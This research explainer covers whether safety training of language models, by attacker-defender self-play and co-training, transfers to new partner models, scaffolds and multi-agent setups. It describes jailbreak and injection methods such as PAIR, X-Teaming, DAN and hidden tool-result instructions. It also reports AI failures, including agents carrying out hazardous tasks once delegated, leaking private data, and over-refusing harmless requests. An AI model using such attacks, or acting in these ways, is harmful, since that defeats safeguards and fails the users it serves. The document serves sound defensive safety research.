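# Transfer of Multi-Agent Safety Training to Unseen Partner Models and Architectures

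## What it means for safety training to transfer to unseen partners

Multi-agent safety training makes a language model safer by having it interact with other models while it learns. Usually, one model tries to get another to do something harmful, a judge scores the outcome, and training updates one or both models. This is useful because a model can keep generating new attacks long after a fixed list of test prompts has become outdated. After training, however, the model interacts with models it never trained with. The training *transfers* if the model still behaves safely with these new partners.

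In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company trains an assistant to refuse harmful requests from copies of itself. By the end of training, the copies rarely succeed. A customer then puts the assistant into a purchasing system with four other agents, one of which runs on another developer's model. The customer's software formats prompts in a way the assistant has never seen, gives it an email tool, and lets two of the other agents send it messages. The low failure rate from training is still correct, but it was measured under conditions that no longer apply.

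The training setup in this example matches current practice. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, Qwen3-8B is both the attacker and the defender, and a larger Qwen model is the judge. The only model from another family is Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which rewrote about 10,000 tasks into adversarial ones to prepare the attacker before it began training against the defender.

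### Agents, judges and partners

A language model only turns text into more text. It becomes an *agent* when software called a *scaffold*, or in many papers a harness, runs it in a loop. The scaffold assembles a prompt, the model answers, and the scaffold carries out any action the answer specifies (running code, searching the web, sending a message) and puts the result into the next prompt. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent in a team by its model, role, tools, network connections and initial tasks, and the paper's software sets each of these separately. Safety training changes only the model, while a customer can change the other four in an afternoon.

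*Safety fine-tuning* is training that a developer gives a model, after it has learned language in general, to change how it handles dangerous requests. In some of this training, the model learns to imitate good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, a judge (usually a second model) scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

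*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to decide whether a request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The model under training gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the reverse. If both amounts are 1 and a small formatting bonus is ignored, refusing a harmful request or helpfully answering a harmless one scores 2, refusing a harmless request scores 0, and complying with a harmful one scores −2. Without the second reward, a model that refused everything would always get the maximum score.

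The *defender model* is the model whose safety is at stake. An *attacker model* is one trained or prompted to make the defender misbehave, and a *partner model* is any other model the defender exchanges messages with, adversarial or not. The *training pool* is the set of opponents and partners a defender meets in training. A *held-out partner* is one that researchers keep out of the pool and use only for testing. In *self-play*, a single model plays both attacker and defender, as in Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam. Attacker-defender co-training, where both sides learn during the same run, can also use two separate models.

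### Four things that can be new

The purchasing system differs from the training setup in the partner's model family, the partner's strategy, the scaffold, and the *communication topology* (which agents can message which others). In experiments, a model can cope with one of these changes and fail on another.

The easiest kind of unseen partner to demonstrate is one that uses a new strategy. After Self-RedTeam training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 0.2% of plainly worded harmful prompts, a type that made up a quarter of its training material. X-Teaming, an attack planned over several turns of conversation, succeeded against the same trained model 80% of the time. Part of the gap comes from how the attacks were measured, because an adaptive attacker gets more chances than a single prompt. X-Teaming also used GPT-4o as its planner, so both the strategy and the model family were new, and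 we can't tell how much each contributed to the 80%.

A *model family* is a group of models that share a developer, a base model or a training lineage, such as Qwen or Llama. To isolate the effect of changing a model's partner, an experiment has to keep everything else the same. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing this. It tested six models on 49 hazardous tasks, first alone and then in pairs, where a "principal" received the task and could pass work to a "subordinate". GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of the tasks alone, 36.7% as the subordinate of an identical copy, and 61.2% as the subordinate of a more permissive principal.

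By the study's own scoring, the GPT-5 principal passed on harmful intent in only 2% of tasks, so the subordinate was mostly carrying out instructions from which the principal had removed that intent. Ying and colleagues conclude that the removal was often incomplete, but some of the 36.7% may equally be harmless work. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the clearer case, because its principal kept the harmful intent in 65% of tasks, and full execution rose from 30.6% alone to 77.6% in a pair. However, the principal's instructions also included a deadline or some other pressure to finish, which the single agent did not face. Without that pressure, DeepSeek's figure fell to 46.9%, still well above 30.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure fell from 20.4% alone to 4.1% in a pair, mostly because its principal refused outright.

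Topology can also create a weakness that a single agent does not have. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, kept the model, tools and browser fixed and changed only whether one agent or a team did the browsing. One of their attacks gets agents to hand a task back and forth until the system stalls, so it has no effect on a single agent, which has nobody to hand the task to. Against teams, it succeeded 80% of the time on average for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it in 92% of cases. Single-agent testing would not have revealed this difference between the models.

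The scaffold is the least visible of the four, since the weights stay the same and the user may see no difference. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models and compared attack success with no scaffold and inside each of five scientific scaffolds. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of requests without a scaffold and on 72% inside DrugAgent, a drug-discovery scaffold. ChemToolAgent and Biomni raised the rate to 20% and 24%. CACTUS and STELLA changed it by at most 2 percentage points, and CACTUS lowered the success of an adaptive attack on GPT-5.2 by 20 points.

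Outside chemistry, the effect is smaller but just as dependent on the model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) compares how well agents follow banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. Pooled over four models, scores differ little between scaffolds, ranging from 87.3% to 92.1% correct. However, one Qwen model is the most compliant of the four in a scaffold with a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant when it has to search for the policy text (82.1%). The confidence intervals of neighboring models overlap, so the exact rankings are uncertain, but the change in rank suggests that results from one scaffold shouldn't be relied on alone.

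A scaffold can also remove protection without changing the model's behavior. *ChannelGuard* (2026) traces what first stopped each attack on five agent models. For attacks through tools and memory, much of GPT-5's good score came from a filter run by its cloud provider, Azure, while Claude's and Llama's came mainly from the models themselves. Two models with equal scores can therefore differ in how well they resist attacks once a customer moves to another host.

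A model that passes separate tests of a new attack strategy and a new scaffold can still fail when the two are combined. The strongest example in Lee and colleagues' data is GPT-5.5. PAIR, an adaptive attack in which an attacker model rewrites its request based on earlier answers, succeeded on 1 of 50 requests (2%) against the bare model. Direct requests succeeded no more often inside a biomedical scaffold called STELLA than against the bare model. But PAIR succeeded on 27 of 50 requests (54%) when GPT-5.5 was inside STELLA. An evaluator who tested PAIR only on the bare model and STELLA only with direct requests would have approved both. The researchers ran PAIR only once per configuration and don't know which part of the scaffold is responsible, but a 52-point gap on 50 requests is too large to attribute to noise.

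### Attack success rate, benign compliance and the transfer gap

*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the number of attacks that produce unsafe behavior divided by the number of attempts. It depends on what counts as an attempt. For single-turn prompts, Lee and colleagues sample three answers to each request and count a success if any is harmful. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, that rule would give an ASR of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Two papers can therefore report very different rates for the same model and both be correct.

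A low ASR by itself shows little, because a model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. A useful test also measures *benign compliance*, the share of harmless requests a model answers. Liu and colleagues compared their method, Self-RedTeam, with another safeguarding method, LLM-LAT. On Llama-3.1-8B, LLM-LAT brought harmful answers close to zero, but it also cut benign compliance from 92.4% to 0.4% on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions that look dangerous. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut benign compliance from 94.8% to 55.2%. Self-RedTeam stayed near 95% on both models. A model at 0.4% is almost useless for this kind of question, although LLM-LAT might have done better with different settings, since Liu and colleagues were comparing it with their own method.

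An agent can also have a misleadingly low ASR because it is incompetent. If it never manages to install a malicious package, it will never leak a password through it. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, pairs each of its 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin that requires the same workflow. A risky task counts toward the safety score only if the agent can complete the twin. Claude Opus 4.8, in the Claude Code scaffold, completed 92.0% of the twins and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted. This control matters even more for an agent in a new scaffold, because the scaffold may have broken the agent's tools. Without the control, broken tools would raise the safety score.

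The *transfer gap* is the difference between safety measured with training partners and safety measured with held-out ones. In an invented example:

- With training partners: ASR 4%, benign compliance 95%.
- With held-out partners: ASR 31%, benign compliance 80%.

The gap is 27 points in attack success rate (ASR) and 15 points in benign compliance. Reporting only ASR would miss that the defender also complies less often with benign requests from unseen partners.

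A defender that fails 60% of the time against every partner has a gap of zero, so the gap has to be read alongside the underlying failure rates. A held-out attacker may also simply be stronger than those in the training pool, in which case a gap would appear even if the training had transferred fully. Running the untrained model against the same attacker controls for this. For Qwen2.5-7B, X-Teaming succeeded 88% of the time before Self-RedTeam training and 80% after it, so the training removed about 9% of the failures. It removed 39% of the failures against PAIR (from 30.5% to 18.5%) and 94% of those on plain harmful prompts (from 2.7% to 0.2%). Some of the benefit therefore carried over to attackers outside the training pool, though very little to X-Teaming, the multi-turn attacker. The 80% figure alone would have suggested that none had. Cross-play matrices extend this comparison to many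 pairs by testing every defender against partners from every other training run.

### Hostile and cooperative partners

All of these measures best fit a *hostile* partner, which tries to cause the unsafe outcome. Transfer then means that the defender resists attacks it has never seen. Most partners in a real system are *cooperative* and try to complete the shared task, so the defender has to stay both useful and safe. Refusing to deal with an unfamiliar partner is a good response to an attacker but a failure when the partner is cooperative.

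Often the defender can't tell which kind of partner it has met. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) is a benchmark built around this difficulty. A user's assistant, with access to the user's emails and records, negotiates with an outside company's agent over travel, a house purchase or insurance. The outside agent mixes improper requests into otherwise normal business. For example, an assistant looking for a house has to mention that the buyers need a guest room, but it has no reason to reveal who visits, how often and from where. The benchmark scores both leaks and how much of the plan the assistant completes. On the travel tasks, GPT-5 leaked private information in 88.5% of attacks and completed 96.6% of the plan, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 27.6% and completed 83.1%. Safer models don't always complete less, though. On attacks aimed at unauthorized actions, Claude Sonnet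 4.0 gave in to 4.4% and completed 94.3% of the plan, about as much as GPT-5, which gave in to 55.3%.

Safety training can also be cooperative. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) introduces WaltzRL, in which one model answers the user, a second gives it feedback, and both earn their reward from the same outcome, so neither is rewarded for an unsafe answer. Transfer here would mean that the feedback model could help a model it had never given feedback to. The paper leaves that to future work because it fits the feedback model to one partner.

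When every agent cooperates, there are no attacks for ASR to count, so researchers need another reference point. Srinivasan and colleagues use the same model working alone. They asked for a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, with targets for catching cases and for cost that could not both be met. Both the single agent and a team of nine copies, one manager and eight coders who could not message each other, had to choose where to compromise. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's, even though every partner was a copy of the same model and none was hostile. The transcripts suggest this was largely due to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own module and were less likely to test whether the whole program was safe, or to step in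 when it wasn't. The drop on the same task was about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and about 5 for Opus 4.1.

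## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

Developers have usually hardened language models in two separate stages, first searching for prompts that break the current version and then retraining it on those prompts. But an attacker that trains against a fixed model can keep exploiting the first weakness it finds. Attacker-defender co-training combines the two stages in one loop, so the attacker has to find new weaknesses as the defender improves.

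The attacks in that loop shape what the defender learns. Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' self-play method, is useful for studying transfer because the defender's only opponent is the same model playing the attacker.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

A round starts from a *seed*, a plainly worded prompt from the public dataset WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues sampled 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half benign. The benign ones resemble harmful requests but lack the harmful intent, for example by asking for a program that reads public government files rather than deleting them.

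Half of the seeds of each kind go straight to the defender, and the attacker rewrites the rest. It must disguise harmful requests while keeping their intent, and make benign ones look suspicious while keeping them harmless. The defender's training data is therefore split equally among plain harmful, plain benign, rewritten harmful, and rewritten benign prompts.

The attacker and the defender each write out private reasoning before giving a public answer. The defender receives only the attacker's public answer, which is the rewritten prompt, and replies to it. Neither role sees the other's reasoning and the judge ignores it, so the attacker can plan how to disguise the prompt without revealing the plan.

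The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. The algorithm turns its three labels (harmful prompt, harmful reply, refusal) into four reward terms:

- R_harm is worth ±r₁ to the defender, for a harmless or a harmful reply.
- R_refusal is worth ±r₂, for a right or a wrong choice between refusing and answering.
- R_format is a small bonus or penalty for either role, depending on whether its output keeps reasoning and answer properly apart.
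- R_revision applies only to the attacker. It is positive if the judge's harmful-or-benign label for the rewritten prompt matches the seed's, and negative otherwise.

The totals are:

R_defender = R_harm + R_refusal + R_format

R_attacker = −R_harm − R_refusal + R_format + R_revision

The harm and refusal terms cancel between the two roles, so the core of the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender would be safe against any prompt.

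The benign seeds stop the defender from earning the maximum reward by refusing everything. R_refusal can't do this alone, because refusing everything would still earn the maximum if every seed were harmful. With half the prompts benign, and r₁ and r₂ both 1, refusing everything averages 1 point per round, while a defender that tells the two kinds apart averages 2. The benign seeds need rewriting too, because otherwise the defender could learn to refuse anything phrased elaborately.

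R_revision preserves this balance, since without it the attacker could drift toward turning every seed into the same kind of prompt. But it depends only on the harmful-or-benign label, so an attacker that moves from one harmful topic to another still gets the bonus, even though its instructions tell it to stay on topic.

### Learning two opposed roles with one set of weights

Self-RedTeam updates a single set of weights from both players' rewards, which pull in opposite directions. The algorithm, REINFORCE++, computes an *advantage* for each token, a measure of how well the output did:

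A = R − β Σ log(π / π_ref)

Here R is the role's total reward, π is the current model's probability for a token, π_ref is the original model's probability for it, and β is 0.01. The sum runs from the current token to the end of the output and penalizes drift from the original model. The algorithm then normalizes the advantages separately for attacker and defender outputs, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, with a cap on the size of each step.

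Suppose the defender wins nine of ten games, and each role gets +2 for a win and −2 for a loss, ignoring the drift penalty and bonuses. If the algorithm normalized both roles' rewards together, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 2. Each failed attack would get −1 and the successful one +1, so the update would mostly teach the model that attacking is bad. The attacker's rewards alone have a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so normalizing them separately gives the successful attack +3 and each failed one about −0.33. The model then learns which attack was better than the others, even when most fail. Liu and colleagues found separate normalization critical for training both roles in one model.

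The game rewards replies for safety but not for quality, and the model's general answers got worse under it. Liu and colleagues therefore added a supervised loss, L = −E[log π(y | x)], which trains the model to reproduce a given response y to a prompt x. The 30,000 examples are harmless requests with responses the model wrote before training on the game. The loss keeps the model's behavior on everyday questions close to what it was, while the game changes its behavior on dangerous ones.

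### What self-play adds to ordinary safety training

Liu and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and an "abliterated" Llama-3.1-8B, a version with its tendency to refuse removed. Failure rates fell most in percentage terms on plainly worded harmful prompts, where they were already low. On plain prompts from WildGuardTest, a safety test set, Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, which are a harder test, the failure rate fell from 86.4% to 48.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 99.1% to 24.0% for the abliterated Llama.

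Defender-only training is a better baseline than the untrained model, which almost any safety training would improve on. It uses the same reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, with no attacker. Liu and colleagues compared it with training against an attacker on Qwen2.5-14B, running each method with and without the supervised loss. In the table, the first three columns of numbers show the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded. DAN is a collection of handwritten prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. "Benign answered" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts the model answered. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to everyday requests over those of a stronger model.

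| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak, disguised | HarmBench, disguised | DAN | Benign answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender-only | 51.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender-only + supervised loss | 50.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play + supervised loss | 37.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

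Without the supervised loss, self-play makes the model clearly safer than defender-only training does, but both make it much worse at answering everyday requests. Adding the loss restores the quality of those answers but reduces the safety gain. Failures on WildJailbreak rise from 27.2% to 37.2%, and self-play no longer does better than defender-only training on DAN.

The full method's advantage is even narrower on the smaller models. With the supervised loss, Qwen2.5-7B fails on 48.9% of disguised WildJailbreak prompts after self-play and on 56.6% after defender-only training. On HarmBench and DAN, defender-only training is ahead by less than a percentage point. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern. Self-play thus leads most consistently on WildJailbreak, which shares a source with the training seeds, and this is not the pattern broad transfer would produce.

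The comparison also changes two things at once. The defender-only models trained on unmodified seed prompts, while self-play added both disguised prompts and an attacker that keeps adapting. Separating their effects would require an experiment with an attacker that rewrites prompts but doesn't learn.

Hidden reasoning seems to prevent over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B but isn't generally necessary. Llama trained by self-play without it answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 93.6% under the full method, which includes reasoning and the supervised loss. Qwen2.5-14B answered 94.8% without reasoning, kept its AlpacaEval score, and was safer on disguised prompts than under the full method.

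Liu and colleagues' attacker-only experiment gives the clearest evidence for letting both sides learn. They trained an attacker against a fixed defender, then had GPT-4o classify about 250 of its attacks using a published list of 35 tactics. One tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story or context, accounted for 86.3% of them, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics, calculated as 2^H where H is the entropy of the distribution, was 4.6 in self-play and 1.9 in the attacker-only run. The attacker facing a fixed defender also drifted toward a few topics regardless of its seed.

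A defender trained against only the attacker-only model would have seen little besides one trick. Self-play produces more varied attacks, but five of the 35 tactics still cover about 99% of them, and every attack fits in a single message.

### Attack systems the defender never met

Liu and colleagues tested the three Qwen models against attack systems not used in training. These were PAIR, the multi-turn X-Teaming, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts by selection and mutation. The table shows attack success rates in percent before and after training.

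| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

The success rate falls in every cell, so the partial transfer is not limited to Qwen2.5-7B. The safety carries over best to PAIR, which produces a single disguised message much like the ones the defender trained on. X-Teaming still succeeds most of the time. It breaks a harmful request into sub-questions that each look harmless, and the training game rewards the defender for answering questions that look harmless and are. Since the game always ends after one reply, it doesn't teach the model to judge a conversation as a whole. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the setup.

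The X-Teaming numbers are also rough. The test covered 50 harmful behaviors, so Qwen2.5-7B's 8-point drop is only 4 behaviors, which could be due to chance. Across the three models, the total fell from 126 of 150 to 104 of 150, which is more convincing.

GPT-4o planned the X-Teaming attacks, but Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from the defender's own family, wrote the messages. An unfamiliar writing style therefore can't explain the defender's poor result. The test also doesn't show how the same defender would handle multi-turn attacks written by a Llama or GPT model.

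The gains do not appear to depend on the training judge. A classifier other than that judge scored PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o scored X-Teaming. When Liu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with a newer judge, Qwen3Guard, the model scored slightly better on most of the safety tests.

### One model or two

Self-RedTeam's main design choice is to have the attacker and defender share weights. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. First, a second model would double the memory or force parts of the pipeline to take turns on the hardware. Their full runs take two to four hours on four GPUs. Second, a model that attacks itself can find its own blind spots instead of overfitting to an outside adversary's habits. But training this way can also limit transfer, because the model can't practice resisting attacks it can't come up with.

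Sharing weights also lets the attacker pick up what the defender learns, such as refusing requests. When Liu and colleagues sampled rewriting requests during training, Llama-3.1-8B in the attacker role refused 25.3% of them (1,144 of 4,527). The Qwen models refused at most 0.11%, and the abliterated Llama refused 7.2%. They attribute the difference to Llama's general tendency to over-refuse. The Llama defender still improved, but it didn't face a real attack in the rounds where the attacker refused.

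Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Meta, introduced AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. AdvGame trains the attacker and defender at the same time, as two models with separate weights. They argue that sharing weights mixes two conflicting objectives, narrows the attacks the model explores, and can lead to degenerate outcomes such as an attacker that refuses to attack. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

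That last objection is serious for anyone releasing the weights, because a Self-RedTeam model has practiced writing jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend telling the model in its system prompt to reject attack instructions, running a safety classifier alongside it, and restricting downloads. Their attack success rates don't measure this risk, because the tests always address the model as a defender. Using separate weights for the attacker and defender doesn't fully solve the problem, because an ordinary Qwen model already rewrites harmful prompts on request almost every time.

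### How AdvGame changes the game

AdvGame keeps the harmful and benign seeds but has each role produce two outputs instead of one. The attacker writes two versions of a seed, and a judge discards any that change the seed's meaning. The defender writes two replies to each remaining prompt. The judge then picks the more helpful reply if the seed is benign, or the better "deflection" if it is harmful. A deflection offers safe, related information instead of the harmful content.

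Paulus and colleagues use pairs because language models are better at comparing two answers than at giving one answer a reliable score. The training loss for the defender, a version of direct preference optimization, is:

ℓ = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) π_ref(y_l | x) / ( π_ref(y_w | x) π(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here x is the attacker's prompt, y_w the winning reply, y_l the losing one, and π_ref the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for the winning reply over the losing one grows relative to the original model's. The attacker's loss has the same form, with its two prompts in place of the two replies.

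In AdvGame, the defender should answer benign requests helpfully and deflect harmful ones, and the judge swaps these criteria for the attacker. On a harmful seed, the better attack gets the more compliant reply, and on a benign seed it gets the stronger deflection. The attacker therefore gains by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The game is non-zero-sum, since a gibberish reply is bad for the defender without being good for the attacker. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, and a defender trained against such attacks would learn little about real ones.

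Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as defenders. The attacker for Qwen also started from Qwen2.5-7B, but the attacker for Llama started from the abliterated version because the ordinary one refuses to write attacks. The attacker and defender have separate weights, but each defender still trains against its own model family.

They then compared the result with Self-RedTeam, using Liu and colleagues' published Qwen model and a Llama model that they trained themselves with the published code. On Qwen, AdvGame did much better on nearly everything:

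- Failures on disguised HarmBench prompts were 31.6% for the original model, 16.8% after Self-RedTeam and 4.7% after AdvGame.
- PAIR succeeded 45.0% of the time against the original, 37.2% against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame.
- GCG, which uses access to the model's weights to find unreadable attack strings, succeeded 61.6%, 23.4% and 25.3% of the time, so here Self-RedTeam was slightly ahead.

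AdvGame's design targets readable attacks, which explains the GCG result. The Llama version had bigger weaknesses. Its failure rate on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, although three other defenses brought the rate on a closely related Llama model to 1% or less. It also answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to the weaker Llama attacker, which they think produced too narrow a range of benign disguises.

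The retest by Paulus and colleagues also bears on how much of Self-RedTeam's own safety transfers. Liu and colleagues found that training cut PAIR's success on Qwen2.5-7B by 39%, while Paulus and colleagues found a cut of 17% on the published model. On DAN, Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%, but the retest found 36.3% both before and after training. The two teams used different judges on DAN and may have used different settings, so neither set of results is conclusive, but the disagreement is a reason to treat a single measurement of transfer with caution.

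The retest also includes a small cross-play result, since the AdvGame attacker comes from a different training run. Given ten tries at each HarmBench behavior, this attacker broke the original Qwen model on 55.6% of behaviors and the Self-RedTeam model on 40.9%. Self-RedTeam's training therefore partly carried over to an attacker with the same base model but different training.

### How much of the gain comes from separate weights

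AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in many ways besides using separate weights, so its lead doesn't show that separate weights are better. AdvGame used a larger judge and up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs. It also generated its training text with a running average of each model's recent weights instead of the latest ones, which makes training more stable. Paulus and colleagues removed some of these features one at a time. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B.

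| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench, disguised | WildJailbreak, disguised | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no weight averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Removing the weight averaging hurt AdvGame the most. Without it, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though it still had separate weights and a non-zero-sum game. None of the ablations used one model for both roles while keeping everything else the same, so the case against shared weights depends on the arguments above and on the Llama attacker's refusals. The closest comparison is a variant of AdvGame that used scalar rewards, as Self-RedTeam does, instead of pairwise preferences.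 It failed on 22.3% of disguised WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam, but it also differed from Self-RedTeam in its non-zero-sum game and larger judge.

The row with the attacker that doesn't learn to attack fills the gap in Liu and colleagues' defender-only comparison. That attacker learned only to write in the right format, so the defender still saw fresh, rewritten prompts, but the prompts never became more effective. Training against it produced 87% of AdvGame's improvement on WildJailbreak and nearly all of it on HarmBench, so most of the benefit on these tests came from practicing on rewritten prompts. Letting the attacker learn to attack roughly halved the remaining WildJailbreak failures, from 16.6% to 8.5%.

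### Moving the loop to agents that use tools

Unlike a chat model, an agent can fail through its actions as well as its text. An attack on an agent may appear in the user's request, a tool's description, or the text a tool returns. *AgentSafeEvo* (October 2026) extends co-training to this setting. Its attacker writes an entire task, including the user query, the tool definitions, and the results the tools will return. The defender then works through the task over several turns. The attacker and defender have separate weights, though both start from Qwen3-8B.

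Writing a coherent task is much harder than rewriting a prompt, so before the game the attacker is trained with supervision on a mix of adversarial tasks written by Gemini and about as many benign tasks. In the game, the attacker writes several tasks from each seed, and the defender attempts each task several times. A judge scores every attempt +1 or −1 for safety, and +1 or −1 for utility, which is whether the defender completed the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward for a task is the negative of the defender's average score. The utility score serves the same purpose as Self-RedTeam's benign seeds, because an agent loses points if it abandons a whole task over one malicious line.

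This reward has a flaw that the researchers had to correct. Suppose the defender attempts a task four times and scores −2 every time. The attacker gets the top reward, but the defender learns nothing, because the algorithm learns from differences between attempts and there are none. A task on which the defender scores 2, 2, −2 and −2 is far more instructive, yet it earns the attacker 0. The researchers therefore give each task a weight:

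w = 1 + λ (σ − σ̄) / max |σ′ − σ̄|

Here σ is the standard deviation of the defender's scores on that task, σ̄ is the average standard deviation over all tasks from the same seed, and the maximum is taken over those tasks. Tasks that the defender sometimes passes and sometimes fails count for more in both models' updates, and the constant λ sets the strength of this effect.

The comparison with a fixed attacker is cleaner here than in Self-RedTeam. The baseline attacker has had supervised training and keeps writing new tasks, but it doesn't learn from the game. On Agent-SafetyBench, which tests agents in simulated environments, the attack success rate fell from 49.1% for the untrained model to 31.0% after training against the fixed attacker, 22.9% when the attacker also learned, and 17.8% with the task weights added. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, the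 harm score fell from 50.4 to 30.0 with the fixed attacker and to 6.5 with the full method.

On AgentDojo, which tests malicious instructions hidden in tool results, training against the fixed attacker cut attack success from 22.2% to 6.7%. The full method barely improved on this, reaching 6.2%, though the agent completed more of its tasks under attack (66.5% compared with 61.4%). As with AdvGame, an attacker that learns helps most where training against the fixed one leaves many failures.

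The full method also raised the agent's accuracy on ToolHop, a test of chained tool use, from 21.8% to 48.0%, compared with 39.4% with training against a fixed attacker. It is therefore unlikely that the agent became safer by doing less.

The researchers also saved attackers and defenders at different stages of training and played them against each other on 100 seeds that neither side had trained on. Later defenders did better against every attacker, including the early ones, so the defender did not forget old attacks as it learned to resist new ones. The final attacker still succeeded on 49.8% of tasks against the final defender, compared with 92.6% against the untrained one. All of these attackers and defenders came from the same training run, so the results measure progress within that run, not transfer to attackers from outside it.

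The attacker's skill carried over to other model families. After co-training against Qwen3-8B, its success rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama-3.3-70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5. Training against an 8-billion-parameter model was evidently enough to uncover weaknesses that much larger models share. The experiment doesn't show that a defender can also generalize, since that would require testing the trained Qwen3-8B against attackers trained against Llama or GPT models.

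## What a game-theoretic guarantee covers when the attacker is new

Testing a defender against many attackers doesn't settle how it would handle one that nobody has built yet. A mathematical proof could. Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt, whichever model wrote it. The proof is valid, but it rests on strong premises. The most important one for a new model family is that the training attacker could have written any prompt.

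### The theorem and its proof

In a *two-player zero-sum game*, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so a single number describes the outcome. Here the attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a judge gives the reply a reward r between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply gets −1 and a safe one gets 0 or more. The defender tries to make the average reward V as high as possible and the attacker tries to make it as low as possible:

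min over π_A, max over π_D, of V(π_A, π_D) = E[ r(y_A, y_D) ]

Here π_A and π_D are the strategies of the attacker and the defender, y_A is the attacker's prompt and y_D is the defender's reply.

A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given opponent. At a *Nash equilibrium*, each side plays a best response to the other. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens when both players choose at random with equal odds.

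Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 is that at a Nash equilibrium, r is at least 0 for the defender's reply to any prompt. The proof is by contradiction:

1. A defender that refuses everything never gives an unsafe reply, so it earns at least 0 against any attacker.
2. The equilibrium defender is playing a best response, so it does at least as well as the one that refuses everything. The average reward at equilibrium is therefore at least 0.
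3. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt p. An attacker that always sends p would push the average reward down to −1.
4. The equilibrium attacker could then gain by switching to p, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium. So no such prompt exists.

Step 3 makes the theorem relevant to unseen attackers. The argument only requires that the equilibrium attacker *could* switch to p, even if it never sends p. If that attacker could write any text, the defender would be safe against Llama attackers, GPT attackers and people.

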